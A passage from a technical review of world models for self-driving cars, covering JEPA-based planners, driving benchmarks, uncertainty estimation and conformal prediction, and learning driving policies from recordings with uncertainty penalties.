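| LeWorldModel | 96% |
| DINO-WM | 92% |
| PLDM, an earlier JEPA with a more complicated loss | 78% |

These are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 starting positions. LeWorldModel also did better than the other two models at moving a two-jointed arm, but DINO-WM was slightly better at placing a cube with a robot arm. Both other models beat LeWorldModel in the easiest task, moving from one room to another, perhaps because such a simple scene varies too little for 192 numbers to follow independent bell curves.

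An experiment by Maes and colleagues directly supports LeCun's view of irrelevant detail. When they also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct the picture, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that reconstruction makes the model store visual details that don't matter for control.

But the representation also lost details that could matter. The researchers trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from the 192 numbers. In the cube task, these networks recovered the position of the robot's gripper almost perfectly, but their estimates of its rotation had a correlation of only 0.21 with the truth. With DINO-WM's representation, the correlation was 0.92. In driving, the equivalent would be knowing the position of the vehicle ahead but not its heading, which is often the first sign that it is about to turn.

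Another experiment measured the model's prediction error during unexpected events. The error rose clearly when an object jumped to a random place. It rose less when an object changed colour, and that increase wasn't statistically significant. Ignoring colour is sensible when pushing blocks, but a driving model has to notice changes in colour and brightness to read brake lights and traffic signals.

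### Does a JEPA without a latent variable represent several futures?

LeCun's 2022 slides distinguish a deterministic JEPA from the full version, which has a variable that selects an outcome. LeWorldModel is deterministic. It outputs one representation for a given history and action, and it is trained to minimize squared error. The proof from the section on averaging therefore applies, so its best prediction is the mean of the possible representations.

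Averaging possible futures can make more sense in a representation than in road positions. Suppose the encoder represents a cyclist on the left as (1, 0) and one on the right as (0, 1). The mean, (0.5, 0.5), could signify that the two positions are equally likely, as in a map of occupancy probabilities. But training doesn't guarantee that the encoder will represent positions this way, and a planner that measures distances to a goal doesn't treat the numbers as probabilities.

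Suppose a planner minimizes the squared distance to a goal at (1, 0). Plan A is certain to end at a squared distance of 0.7. Plan B is equally likely to end at the goal or at (0, 1), which is at a squared distance of 2, so its average squared distance is 1. The deterministic model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for plan B and calculates a squared distance of 0.5. The planner therefore chooses plan B, although plan A is better on average. The model underestimates the average squared distance of every uncertain plan by the variance of its outcome, which is 0.5 for plan B.

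A deterministic JEPA can ignore unpredictable details, but it can't represent "the grey car brakes" and "the grey car keeps its speed" as two separate futures that could follow the same action. This hardly matters in Push-T, where no other agent makes decisions and the same push moves the block the same way each time.

### JEPAs on driving data

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) applied these models to real driving recordings. It used the NAVSIM benchmark, in which a system plans a path for the next few seconds of a recorded scene and the path is scored by rules on collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Each model chose from a fixed list of candidate paths by predicting where each would lead, without imitating human drivers.

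LeWorldModel was fast but planned poorly, while DINO-WM and a similar model planned well but needed more than a minute per scene. Zhu and colleagues' model compresses the representation further, keeping a sixteenth as many image patches and a quarter as many numbers per patch. It compares 256 paths in 0.8 seconds, about 100 times faster than the slow models, and scores 23.7 points higher than LeWorldModel over 12,146 test scenes. With 8,192 paths, it ends up an average of 2.8 metres from goals about 20 metres away. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of paths, that larger search would take about 26 seconds.

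The model's goal in this test is the image that the car's camera recorded at the end of the scene, so the model is shown where the other cars ended up. Zhu and colleagues chose this set-up to measure prediction quality separately from any driving policy, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But a car on the road has no such image, and it needs to find out what the grey car will decide.

The best version scored 72.9 out of 100, or 86.5 without the safety terms, such as the one for collisions. The gap is expected because the planner is only optimized to match the final picture, with no penalty for hitting something on the way. A simple network that imitated human drivers, using the same compressed representation and no photograph of the future, scored 85.4 with the safety terms included. The same network scored 80.2 with an untrained compressor. So far, the JEPA has been more useful as preparation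 for imitation than as a planner.

### Generative or not?

*Drive&Gen* describes current driving models as able to generate photorealistic video that follows a user's instructions, and GAIA-1 did this with tokens. LeCun's claim in his 2026 slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data therefore no longer holds for producing video. In the same slides, he advises other researchers to abandon both generative and probabilistic models. Mathieu and colleagues obtained blurred frames in 2015 because they made a single prediction with squared error, and diffusion has removed that problem.

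His narrower claim, that predicting pixels is a poor basis for *planning*, has survived better. *Drive-JEPA* (2026), a driving system that uses V-JEPA to learn from video, criticises video-predicting planners such as Epona for the heavy computation that reconstructing pixels requires. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models*, list scores on the first version of NAVSIM that allow a rough comparison:

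| System | What it learns to predict | Overall score | Collision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Video frames and the car's path | 86.2 | 97.9 |
| World4Drive | Representations | 85.1 | 97.4 |
| Drive-JEPA | Representations, during its pretraining | 89.0 | 98.7 |
| DAWN | Representations | 89.1 | 98.7 |
| DriveSuprim | The car's path, with no world model | 93.5 | 98.6 |

The two systems built on V-JEPA beat the video model by about three points, but the other system that predicts representations scores below it. DriveSuprim, which has no world model, scores highest, but it has an explicit perception stage that the other four lack, so comparing it with them isn't fair. The systems also differ in data, size and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of predicting representations instead of pixels.

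Later results leave the same doubt. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) predicts how the scene's representation changes with each candidate plan, and reports a score of 94.1, just above DriveSuprim. It lists Drive-JEPA at 93.7, whereas Lu and colleagues list it at 89.0, probably because their figure is for a version without a perception stage. *WA-JEPA* (2026) also extends V-JEPA 2 to planning, so some driving researchers now follow LeCun's approach. These planners still learn from recorded human driving, whereas LeCun recommends in his slides searching for actions with a world model.

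DAWN comes closest to treating the future as dependent on the car's plan. It drafts a path, predicts the representation that would follow, revises the path using that prediction, and repeats. Its drafts start from random noise, so it can produce different plans. But for each plan, its predictor outputs only one future, even when a grey car might or might not brake.

We can't tell from these scores whether either kind of model gets rare interactions right. Even if a planner got through all 12,146 of NAVSIM's test scenes without a collision, we could be 95% confident only that it collides in fewer than about one scene in 4,000. On a harder set of scenes from the benchmark's second version, ActWorld-JEPA scores 42.7, compared with 91.6 on the ordinary set. The harder test uses two stages, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but 42.7 still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

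Guan and colleagues warn that a world model can produce realistic video while missing unusual road users or the effect of the car's own behaviour on others. They recommend testing world models by how well the car drives with them in closed loop, how they behave in rare situations, and how well calibrated they are.

Researchers can check the calibration of generative models, an advantage that the NAVSIM scores don't reflect. They can generate a thousand videos of the same junction, count how often a particular car brakes, and compare that frequency with how often real drivers brake. A deterministic JEPA makes only one prediction for each action, so researchers can't check its calibration this way.

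## How can a model tell that it is outside its experience?

Researchers can compare a model's probabilities with what real drivers did, but only for the kinds of scene they have recorded. In an unfamiliar scene, the model still outputs a prediction, which often looks as certain as any other. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros et al., 2025) found that leading trajectory forecasters are vulnerable to differences between training and test data, and to road users who deliberately behave in misleading ways. A car therefore needs a warning sign it can compute before the outcome is known.

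### Why the output is arbitrary

Training reduces a network's errors on the training examples but barely constrains its outputs elsewhere. Henaff and colleagues illustrate this by fitting several models to points that cover only part of a range. The models agree near the points and diverge beyond them.

Suppose a network learns stopping distances from cars that brake at 7.5 metres per second squared from speeds of up to 15 metres per second. The true distance at speed v is v²/15, or 15 metres at the top speed. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or a straight-line function of their input, so a graph of the network's predictions is made of straight segments. If the network keeps the slope it had at 15 metres per second, it predicts 45 metres at 30 metres per second, when the true distance is 60 metres. A network with one more bend just past the data would fit the data equally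 well but predict a different distance at 30 metres per second.

The straight lines can also produce false confidence. Suppose a network computes one score for "yields" and another for "doesn't yield", and softmax turns the difference between them into a probability. If "yields" scores higher by 2, its probability is 88%. If an unfamiliar input lies much further along the same line and the difference grows to 20, the probability rises to 99.9999998%.

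An input can be unfamiliar even if each part of it is familiar. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a model's training data may include a situation and an action separately but never together. Recordings may contain snowy streets and hard braking, for example, but no hard braking on snow.

### Splitting the variance

One way to detect such cases is to train several models on the same data and compare them. If model m predicts that a car will be at position μₘ with variance σₘ², then

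total variance = variance of the μₘ between models + average of the σₘ²

Disagreement between the models' predictions is the epistemic part. The average variance within the models is the aleatoric part. Here are two models, each stating a variance of 4 in both scenes:

| Scene | Model A | Model B | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 m | 10 m | 4 | 0 | 4 |
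| Strange | 4 m | 16 m | 4 | 36 | 40 |

In the strange scene, each prediction is 6 metres from the average, so the variance is 6² = 36. The average is 10 metres in both scenes, so a planner that received only the average could not distinguish them.

The total variance can be large even when a scene is familiar. At the left turn, the grey car has a 70% chance of keeping its speed and a 30% chance of ending up 18 metres further back. If all models agree on this, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 18² = 68, and all of it is aleatoric.

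*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) applies this split to cars on a highway. Its models predict a mean and a variance for a car's acceleration and rate of turning over the next five seconds. The researchers draw random values from these distributions, independently at every time step, and use the equations of motion to compute a path from each set of values. Drawing independently may make the paths too similar, because a driver who accelerates harder than expected usually keeps doing so for a while. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared and steps of a fifth of a second, independent draws spread the final position by about 1.4 metres, while a constant error of the same size would shift it by 6.25 metres.

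### What the estimators cost and what they miss

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. Five networks take five times as much computing as one, both to train and to make each prediction. They can also all make the same mistake. If every network continues the stopping-distance curve with the same slope, they all predict 45 metres, so the epistemic part is zero even though the error is 15 metres.

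Disagreement can also fade during a rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a five-network ensemble with the kind of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of programs that predict in a compressed representation. In four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, they compared 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body position grew. This is probably because the predicted states drift towards those common in the training data, where the networks agree. A driving model with this fault might start from a scene with an overturned lorry and, a few steps later, predict an ordinary queue of traffic.

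The researchers had picked the unfamiliar states because disagreement there was high, so some decline in disagreement was likely by chance alone, but that doesn't explain why the error kept growing. The predicted rewards were also higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator, so a planner could favor such a rollout.

*Dropout* needs only one trained network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this with other selections. Henaff and colleagues add up the variance of the predictions over all d output numbers:

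U = Σⱼ Varₖ[f(s, a, z; θₖ)ⱼ]

Here θₖ stands for the weights that remain after the k-th selection. The latent variable z is the same each time, so U leaves out uncertainty about what other drivers will choose. (The next section explains how they penalise U when they train a policy.)

Dropout saves training time, but each uncertainty estimate still takes many passes through the network, and the size of the estimate depends partly on the dropout rate. Suppose ten units each contribute 1 metre to a prediction of 10 metres. Dropout removes each unit with a probability of 10% and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. The variance is then 10 × 0.1/0.9, or about 1.1 square metres, and it would be the same for any network with these weights, however many recordings it was trained on.

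Another approach compares inputs instead of predictions. The system computes a scene's representation h and measures its distance from the nearest training scenes, or from their average μ:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

C is the covariance of the training representations, so a deviation counts more in directions where the training scenes vary little. This takes only one pass through the network, plus some stored data. But the usual version scores only the situation, not the action, so it would not flag hard braking on snow. It also depends on what the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards road texture, snow and dry asphalt may have the same representation.

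A generative model can instead estimate how likely the scene itself is, but this likelihood can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. This happens partly because the single most likely image can be very different from a typical one. Suppose 1,000 pixels vary independently around medium grey, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical picture has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the plain grey one, so its density is lower by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰. Yet the model would practically never generate the plain grey picture. A camera frame filled by the side of a white lorry might get a high likelihood for a similar reason.

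An *error predictor* is an extra network trained on held-out examples to predict the main model's error. It takes little compute to run, but its output is arbitrary in scenes unlike those examples. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a learned error estimate with a measure of how well the training data covers each action. The paper warns against relying on a model's own uncertainty estimate, because a generative model's estimate can be low even far from its training data.

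### A changed maze

Wen and colleagues compared their own method with eleven other measures in a simulated maze. They trained several world models on one map, opened a door that had been sealed during training, and drove the same routes again. The score is the chance that a frame of the new room gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar frame, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These are some of the results for two of the world models:

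| Measure | DreamerV3 | EMERALD |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the prediction (entropy) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Error in predicting the next frame | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble of small added networks | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Many measures scored below 0.5 because the new room lay behind familiar-looking walls and was easy to predict. A measure that scored 0.10 would be excellent with its sign reversed, but nobody knows in advance whether to reverse the sign for a new kind of unfamiliar situation. For the small ensemble, the sign would have needed reversing for only one of the two models.

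Wen and colleagues' method treats the network's raw outputs as amounts of evidence. If the evidence for all outcomes adds up to S, the doubt is 2/(2 + S). With no evidence the doubt is 1, and with 198 units it is 0.01. An extra training term pulls the evidence towards zero, so it stays high only for combinations of situation and action that the model has experienced. The method multiplies the trust in successive steps of a rollout, so one doubtful step lowers the trust in everything after it, even if later states look familiar. This could help with the fading that Berger and colleagues found.

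In a test with a simulated walking figure, the method raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while entropy raised none. This is promising, but the method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and only in simulation.

### Drawing a region with a guarantee

None of these estimates guarantees how often the true outcome will fall inside the predicted range. *Conformal prediction* can turn them into a region that does have a guarantee:

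1. Set aside n scenes that the model didn't train on.
2. Measure the model's error in each one, such as the distance between a car's predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. In a new scene, draw a circle around the predicted position with this error as its radius.

With 99 scenes and α = 10%, k is 90. If the new scene comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So there is a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, which puts the car inside the circle. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a bad model produces large circles.

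The regions can also vary in size. Engineers can divide each error by the model's stated standard deviation before sorting, then multiply the chosen value by the standard deviation in the new scene. If the chosen value is 1.6, the region extends 3.2 metres either side of the prediction in the familiar scene from the table above, and 10.1 metres in the strange one. Chugh and Dorn apply conformal prediction to their combined aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. However, the region stays small if the models all make the same error.

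The guarantee covers only the average over all scenes. If 90% of scenes are on highways, where the regions contain the car 97% of the time, and 10% are at junctions, where they contain it 27% of the time, the average is 90%. For this reason, *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports results separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving.

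### When the car changes its own data

A car can invalidate the guarantee on its prediction regions by acting on them. If engineers calibrate the regions on data from human drivers, for example, the car may turn left across smaller gaps than those drivers did, and the model's errors may be larger in those situations.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with recordings of a real robot arm. They left the world model unchanged and drew calibration examples mostly from small movements, then tested on mostly large ones, where the model made larger errors. They repeated this 50 times at each strength of shift:

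| Shift towards large movements | Coverage of ordinary 90% regions | Coverage after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% |

Reweighting makes each calibration error count in proportion to

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where P(x) is how often the situation and action x occur under the old policy, and Q(x) is how often they occur under the new one. A classifier can estimate this ratio. If it learns from equal numbers of old and new examples and gives x an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

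At the strongest shift, the correction reduced the 500 calibration examples to the equivalent of only about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5, a common way to stabilise such estimates, reduced coverage to 83.8%.

The experiment was also favourable to reweighting because all examples came from the same 192 recorded movements, so every movement in the test could also appear in the calibration data. If a new driving policy does something that nobody did in the recordings, the calibration data contain no error to reweight. The method also assumes that the same action in the same recorded situation has the same range of outcomes as before. This assumption fails if human drivers pulled out after seeing a flash of headlights that the model's input leaves out.

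An adaptive method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021 needs no estimate of the ratio. It changes the miss rate α used to draw the regions after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which enlarges the next region. A hit raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine hits balance one miss. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% no matter how the data changes, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of that target after 9,100 predictions, or about 15 minutes at ten predictions per second.

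This restores the average miss rate over time but does not ensure safety at any particular moment. The regions grow only after misses, and the misses could all come in the first minute of snow. The car must also wait eight seconds to see the outcome of an eight-second forecast. After many misses, αₜ can fall below zero, and the region then covers every possible position, which makes it correct but useless for planning.

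### Tests of when to trust the model

When two actions are almost equally good, a small prediction error can reverse the choice between them. In other cases, even a large error may not affect the choice. Some recent methods therefore test whether the evidence supports a particular decision.

Kim and colleagues check a planner's choice by comparing it with alternative actions. For each alternative, they take the model's predicted gain from the planner's choice and subtract a penalty. The penalty is the model's estimated error times a factor that is larger when either action is rare in the data. An action that makes up one in 200 examples has a weight of 200 in this calculation. The choice passes if the remaining gain is above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data covers well enough.

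The researchers tested this in simulations of physics, robot arms and block pushing, and on recordings of real robots. They scored decisions by *regret*, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 for the average random one. In simulated block pushing, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead picked the same share of decisions by the image quality of the predicted videos, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

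When only 0.5% of the training clips departed from the usual action, considering more than 16 candidate actions did not improve results. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips from the usual policy reduced it to 0.38. This fits Young's argument that data from the right situation matters more than the amount of data, although the clips from the usual policy also helped a good deal.

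Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use a similar rule. An agent departs from its reference behavior only if

predicted gain − bound on the model's error − estimation error > 0

The bound on the model's error comes from conformal prediction. In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so certifying a gain half as large takes about four times as many observations.

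Neither method was tested on driving, and both need an acceptable fallback when a decision fails their check, as 78% of decisions did in the block-pushing task. A car already halfway across the oncoming lane may have no acceptable fallback. The section on acting under several futures discusses safety filters that use estimates of whether a model is outside its experience.

### Hazards the model cannot represent

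A forecaster's 95% regions can contain the 20 road users it has detected as often as they should, and an undetected pedestrian behind a parked van can still step out in front of the car. An ensemble gives no warning either if all its members work from the same list of road users. Ma and colleagues conclude that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents.

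Engineers can include some of these hazards by using a broader measure of error, such as how close any object came to the car's planned path, whether or not the model had predicted that object. Pedestrians who appeared from behind vans in the held-out scenes would then count as misses, and the car would leave more room on average. But this measure would not show which van has someone behind it, and it would include only surprises that occurred in those scenes and were eventually detected by the sensors.

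Ma and colleagues also want the car to check its model's assumptions while driving, including whether its observations are recent enough and whether a backup manoeuvre is still possible. Such checks can detect the failure of a known assumption, but not of one the designers never identified.

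## Can a car learn to drive from recordings alone?

Recordings of human drivers are plentiful, and a car that learns from them endangers nobody while it learns. But most people drive well most of the time, so the recordings contain very few of the situations that a half-trained car gets into. A network's output is close to arbitrary in those situations, as the previous section explained. This causes different problems for a car that copies the drivers directly and for one that builds a predictive model from the recordings and practises inside it.

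### Copying the driver

The simplest way to use a recording is *imitation*, also called behavioural cloning. A network receives what the driver saw and learns to output what the driver did. Unlike a network that labels photographs, this one affects its own later inputs. If it steers the car a little too far left, the next camera frame shows the road from a little too far left. Human drivers are seldom in that position, so the training data has few examples of steering back, and the next error is likely to be larger. The trained policy therefore brings about situations that differ from those in its training data, a problem engineers call *covariate shift*.

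Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations familiar from the expert's driving, and each step outside the lane costs 1. In the worst case, the car never gets back after its first mistake. A mistake on the first of T steps then costs T, a mistake on the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

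εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is one in 10,000 and there are ten steps a second, the car spends 18 steps outside the lane in a one-minute drive and 72 in a two-minute drive. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figures would be 0.06 and 0.12.

If the car always gets back into its lane within two seconds, a mistake lasts at most 20 steps. The bounds then fall to 1.2 and 2.4, and they grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. So the quadratic growth applies to policies that haven't learned to recover, and recordings of good drivers contain few examples of recovery to learn from.

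### Asking an expert for corrections

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to hand over control gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one, over several training episodes, so the data comes to include the learner's own mistakes. They tested this on two games. The expert was a person in a racing game and a near-perfect planning program in a Mario game. In a later method, *dataset aggregation*, the learner drives, an expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the error then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

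This is awkward on a real road. The learner has to drive and make mistakes, so it no longer learns from recordings alone. The expert also has to judge how far to turn the wheel while the car is doing something else. A safety driver who takes over, as in Kendall and colleagues' lane-following experiment, provides a correction, but only after the car has started to go wrong.

The expert can also be a program. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turns recorded drives into interactive simulations and trains a "teacher" in them by trial and error. The teacher receives information about the scene that a car's cameras don't provide. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns from the teacher's paths. Researchers can give the teacher a different goal, so it can produce examples that the human drivers didn't. With an added search over actions, the teacher averaged 93.57 on the nuPlan benchmark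 and outscored a replay of the human drivers' paths on all three test sets. The replay is at a disadvantage, though, because a recorded path can't adapt when simulated traffic reacts to it.

### The copycat problem

A human driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then sets off. At ten decisions a second, the rule "repeat the previous action" matches the driver on 299 out of 300 decisions, but a car that follows it never sets off.

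*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A network that receives past frames or its own speed can learn this rule more easily than it can learn what a red light looks like. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A copycat network also does well on new recordings, because they contain the same pattern, and fails only when it drives.

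One response is to give the network a single frame, which some researchers found worked better than giving it several. But a single frame doesn't show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing. *Fighting Copycat Agents* instead uses an adversarial training method, which greatly reduced the problem in six simulated control tasks where the network received numbers describing the state instead of images. With images as input, the improvement was not yet significant.

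*Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) found the same shortcut in end-to-end driving models tested on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Models with access to the car's own speed planned mainly from that and made little use of the cameras, and the scenes were simple enough for this to work.

Such models are usually scored by their average distance from the human driver's path, which can even reward bad driving. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by KE:SAI, a research group that organises a driving competition with NVIDIA, points out that a harmless change of speed can score worse than swerving off the road. Suppose one path stays in the lane but is 2 metres a second faster than the human. After four seconds it is 8 metres ahead, and its average error is 4 metres. Another path matches the human's speed but drifts steadily sideways and ends 4 metres away on the pavement,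 with an average error of only 2 metres.

### When a policy exploits its model

A car can practice recovering from mistakes without a real road if it learns a predictive model from the recordings and drives inside that model. Training then exposes the driving policy to the predicted consequences of its own actions. The danger is *model exploitation*, in which the policy learns bad actions because errors in the model make them look good.

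This can happen without any large error. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted cost of about 6.8. With a million plans, the lowest predicted cost will be about 5.1, although the true cost is still 10. Searching more plans with the same model therefore makes the chosen plan's predicted cost more misleading. The search also tends to end up where the model has no data, because its errors are largest there.

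Henaff and colleagues point out that a model's overly optimistic predictions get corrected if the machine can try out its plans. Those predictions lead the machine into situations where they prove wrong, and the outcomes become new training data. A fixed set of recordings doesn't allow this correction.

### Forty-five minutes of Interstate 80

In their 2019 experiment, Henaff and colleagues penalised the policy for going where the model was uncertain. The recordings came from cameras on a 30-storey building overlooking a six-lane stretch of Interstate 80 with an on-ramp, in the San Francisco Bay Area. They cover three 15-minute periods, with traffic ranging from free-flowing to congested. The 5,596 car trajectories contain about 2 million steps, and the researchers kept 10% of them for the final test.

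The model predicts a small map of the car's surroundings seen from above, 117 by 24 pixels, rather than camera pictures. This map, together with the car's position and velocity, makes up the state. One colour channel of the map shows the lane markings, another the neighbouring cars, and a third the car itself. The model receives the last 20 states and an action, and a latent variable z selects one of the possible next states. Training uses the variational loss from the section on camera scenes.

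A model trained with that loss can fail to learn how the driver's actions affect the next state. Suppose a recorded driver brakes and the gap to the car in front grows. The network that chooses z in training receives the real next state as input, so z can encode that the gap grew. The model can then predict the next state correctly without using the brake input, and a policy trained in that model would learn that braking makes no difference.

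Henaff and colleagues' solution is *latent dropout*. At random moments in training, they replace the chosen z with a random draw that contains no information about the future. The model can then predict the growing gap only from the action, so it has to learn what braking does.

They then freeze the model and train the policy to minimise

Σ (C + λU), with λ = 0.5

over all the steps of a rollout. C is the driving cost, which is the closeness to other cars plus 0.2 times the overlap with lane markings. U is the variance of the model's prediction across different dropout masks, the uncertainty estimate that the previous section explained. Before applying the penalty, the researchers subtract the average uncertainty on the training data at the same point in a rollout, divide by its standard deviation, and set negative values to zero. So an ordinary amount of uncertainty costs nothing, and the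 penalty applies only when the model is more uncertain than usual.

The safety distance in the driving cost grows with speed, so a policy could reduce the cost by slowing down. Some policies slowed far too much and sped up only when another car came close. The researchers stopped this by blocking the part of the gradient that led policies to slow down.

### What the penalty changed

In the test, the policy controls one car while all the others follow their recorded paths. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

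| Method | Successful runs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers in the recordings | 100% | 209 m |
| Model of several futures, with penalty and latent dropout | 74.8% | 171 m |
| Model of several futures, with penalty | 71.8% | 167 m |
| Model of a single future, with penalty | 69.1% | 162 m |
| Constant speed and direction ("no action") | 16.2% | 87 m |
| One-step imitation | 7.3% | 74 m |
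| Model of several futures, no penalty | 0% | 17 m |
| Model of a single future, no penalty | 0% | 12 m |

Without the penalty, the policies did worse than a car with nobody touching the controls. Henaff and colleagues also compared the model's predictions for two policies, one with the penalty and one without. Choosing by predicted driving cost alone would have favored the policy without the penalty (0.05 versus 0.13), but its uncertainty was far higher (1,081 versus 0.4). That policy never reached the end of the road, while the one with the penalty succeeded in 73.5% of runs.

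Most of the gain comes from the penalty on *epistemic* uncertainty. It raises the success rate from 0% to 69.1%, even with a model that predicts only a single, increasingly blurred future. Modelling several futures adds 2.7 percentage points, or 5.7 with latent dropout. These are averages over three training runs with a spread of 1 to 3 points, so the 2.7-point gain is not very certain.

Highway driving may understate the value of modelling several futures. On a highway, a policy that chooses a new action ten times a second can often wait to see what the car in front does, so relying on an averaged forecast does little harm. A car can't wait in the same way once it has pulled out in front of oncoming traffic.

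The experiment also suggests that one-step imitation did so badly because its training left out the later effects of its own errors. Henaff and colleagues trained another policy to copy the same drivers, but over many steps inside the single-future model, so that its training included those effects. It succeeded in 63.7% of runs. With the model of several futures, the same method reached only 4.6%, probably because z came from the network that is given the real future, which made the model respond less to the policy's actions. When the researchers trained their best method with z chosen this way, its success rate fell from 72.1% to 30.8%.

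Longer rollouts improved all the methods that train inside the model. But even the best policy failed about once every 680 metres, and Henaff and colleagues acknowledge a sizeable gap between it and human drivers.

### How much does pessimism guarantee?

Penalising uncertainty has become a standard approach in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from a fixed set of data. The best-known version comes from *MOPO* (2020), which replaces the reward r with

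r̃ = r − λu

where u estimates how uncertain the model is about a given situation and action. If a plan has a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 3, and a familiar plan has a reward of 10 and no uncertainty, the policy prefers the uncertain plan when λ is 1 (11 against 10) and the familiar one when λ is 2 (8 against 10).

*MOPO* proves a guarantee for this rule. Assume that the model's predicted total reward for any policy π is wrong by at most λu(π), where u(π) is the total uncertainty the policy is expected to encounter. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised reward. Then, for any other policy π,

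true(π̂) ≥ predicted(π̂) − λu(π̂) ≥ predicted(π) − λu(π) ≥ true(π) − 2λu(π)

The first step holds because the penalty is at least as large as the error. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised reward, and the third uses the error limit again in the other direction. So the learned policy is at most slightly worse than any policy that stays where the model is reliable. If the recordings come from good drivers, those policies include driving roughly as they did.

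The guarantee holds only if u is large enough to cover the model's real error, which nobody can check where there is no data. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), practical versions rely on rules of thumb based on ensembles. The original experiments tried only one such rule, which sets the penalty by the largest aleatoric uncertainty predicted by any model in the ensemble. In traffic, this could penalise the wrong situations. A familiar junction where the oncoming driver may or may not yield would get a high penalty, while an unfamiliar road where all the models make wrong predictions with low uncertainty would get a low one. Henaff and colleagues avoid the first problem by keeping z the same across dropout masks.

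*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how later work often penalises epistemic uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses such a penalty to train policies for real robots. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), from a different field, remarks that MOPO often fails to match the expert even when the data includes expert behaviour.

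Pessimism also helps little once a car is in an unfamiliar situation. If a lorry forces it onto the verge, the model may be uncertain about everything the car could do, and comparing unreliable uncertainty estimates is a poor way to choose an action.

### Other cars that don't react

The replayed traffic in the 2019 experiment can't react to the policy's car. If that car slows down more than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Henaff and colleagues accepted this because simulating drivers who react realistically would have required a policy that drives like a person, which is what they were trying to build.

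Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, measured how much it mattered. They tested the 2019 method again on the same road, first with replayed traffic and then with learned policies controlling the other cars:

| Method | Crashes, replayed traffic | Crashes, traffic controlled by the improved policy | Crashes, traffic controlled by the 2019 policy |
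|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 25.2% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
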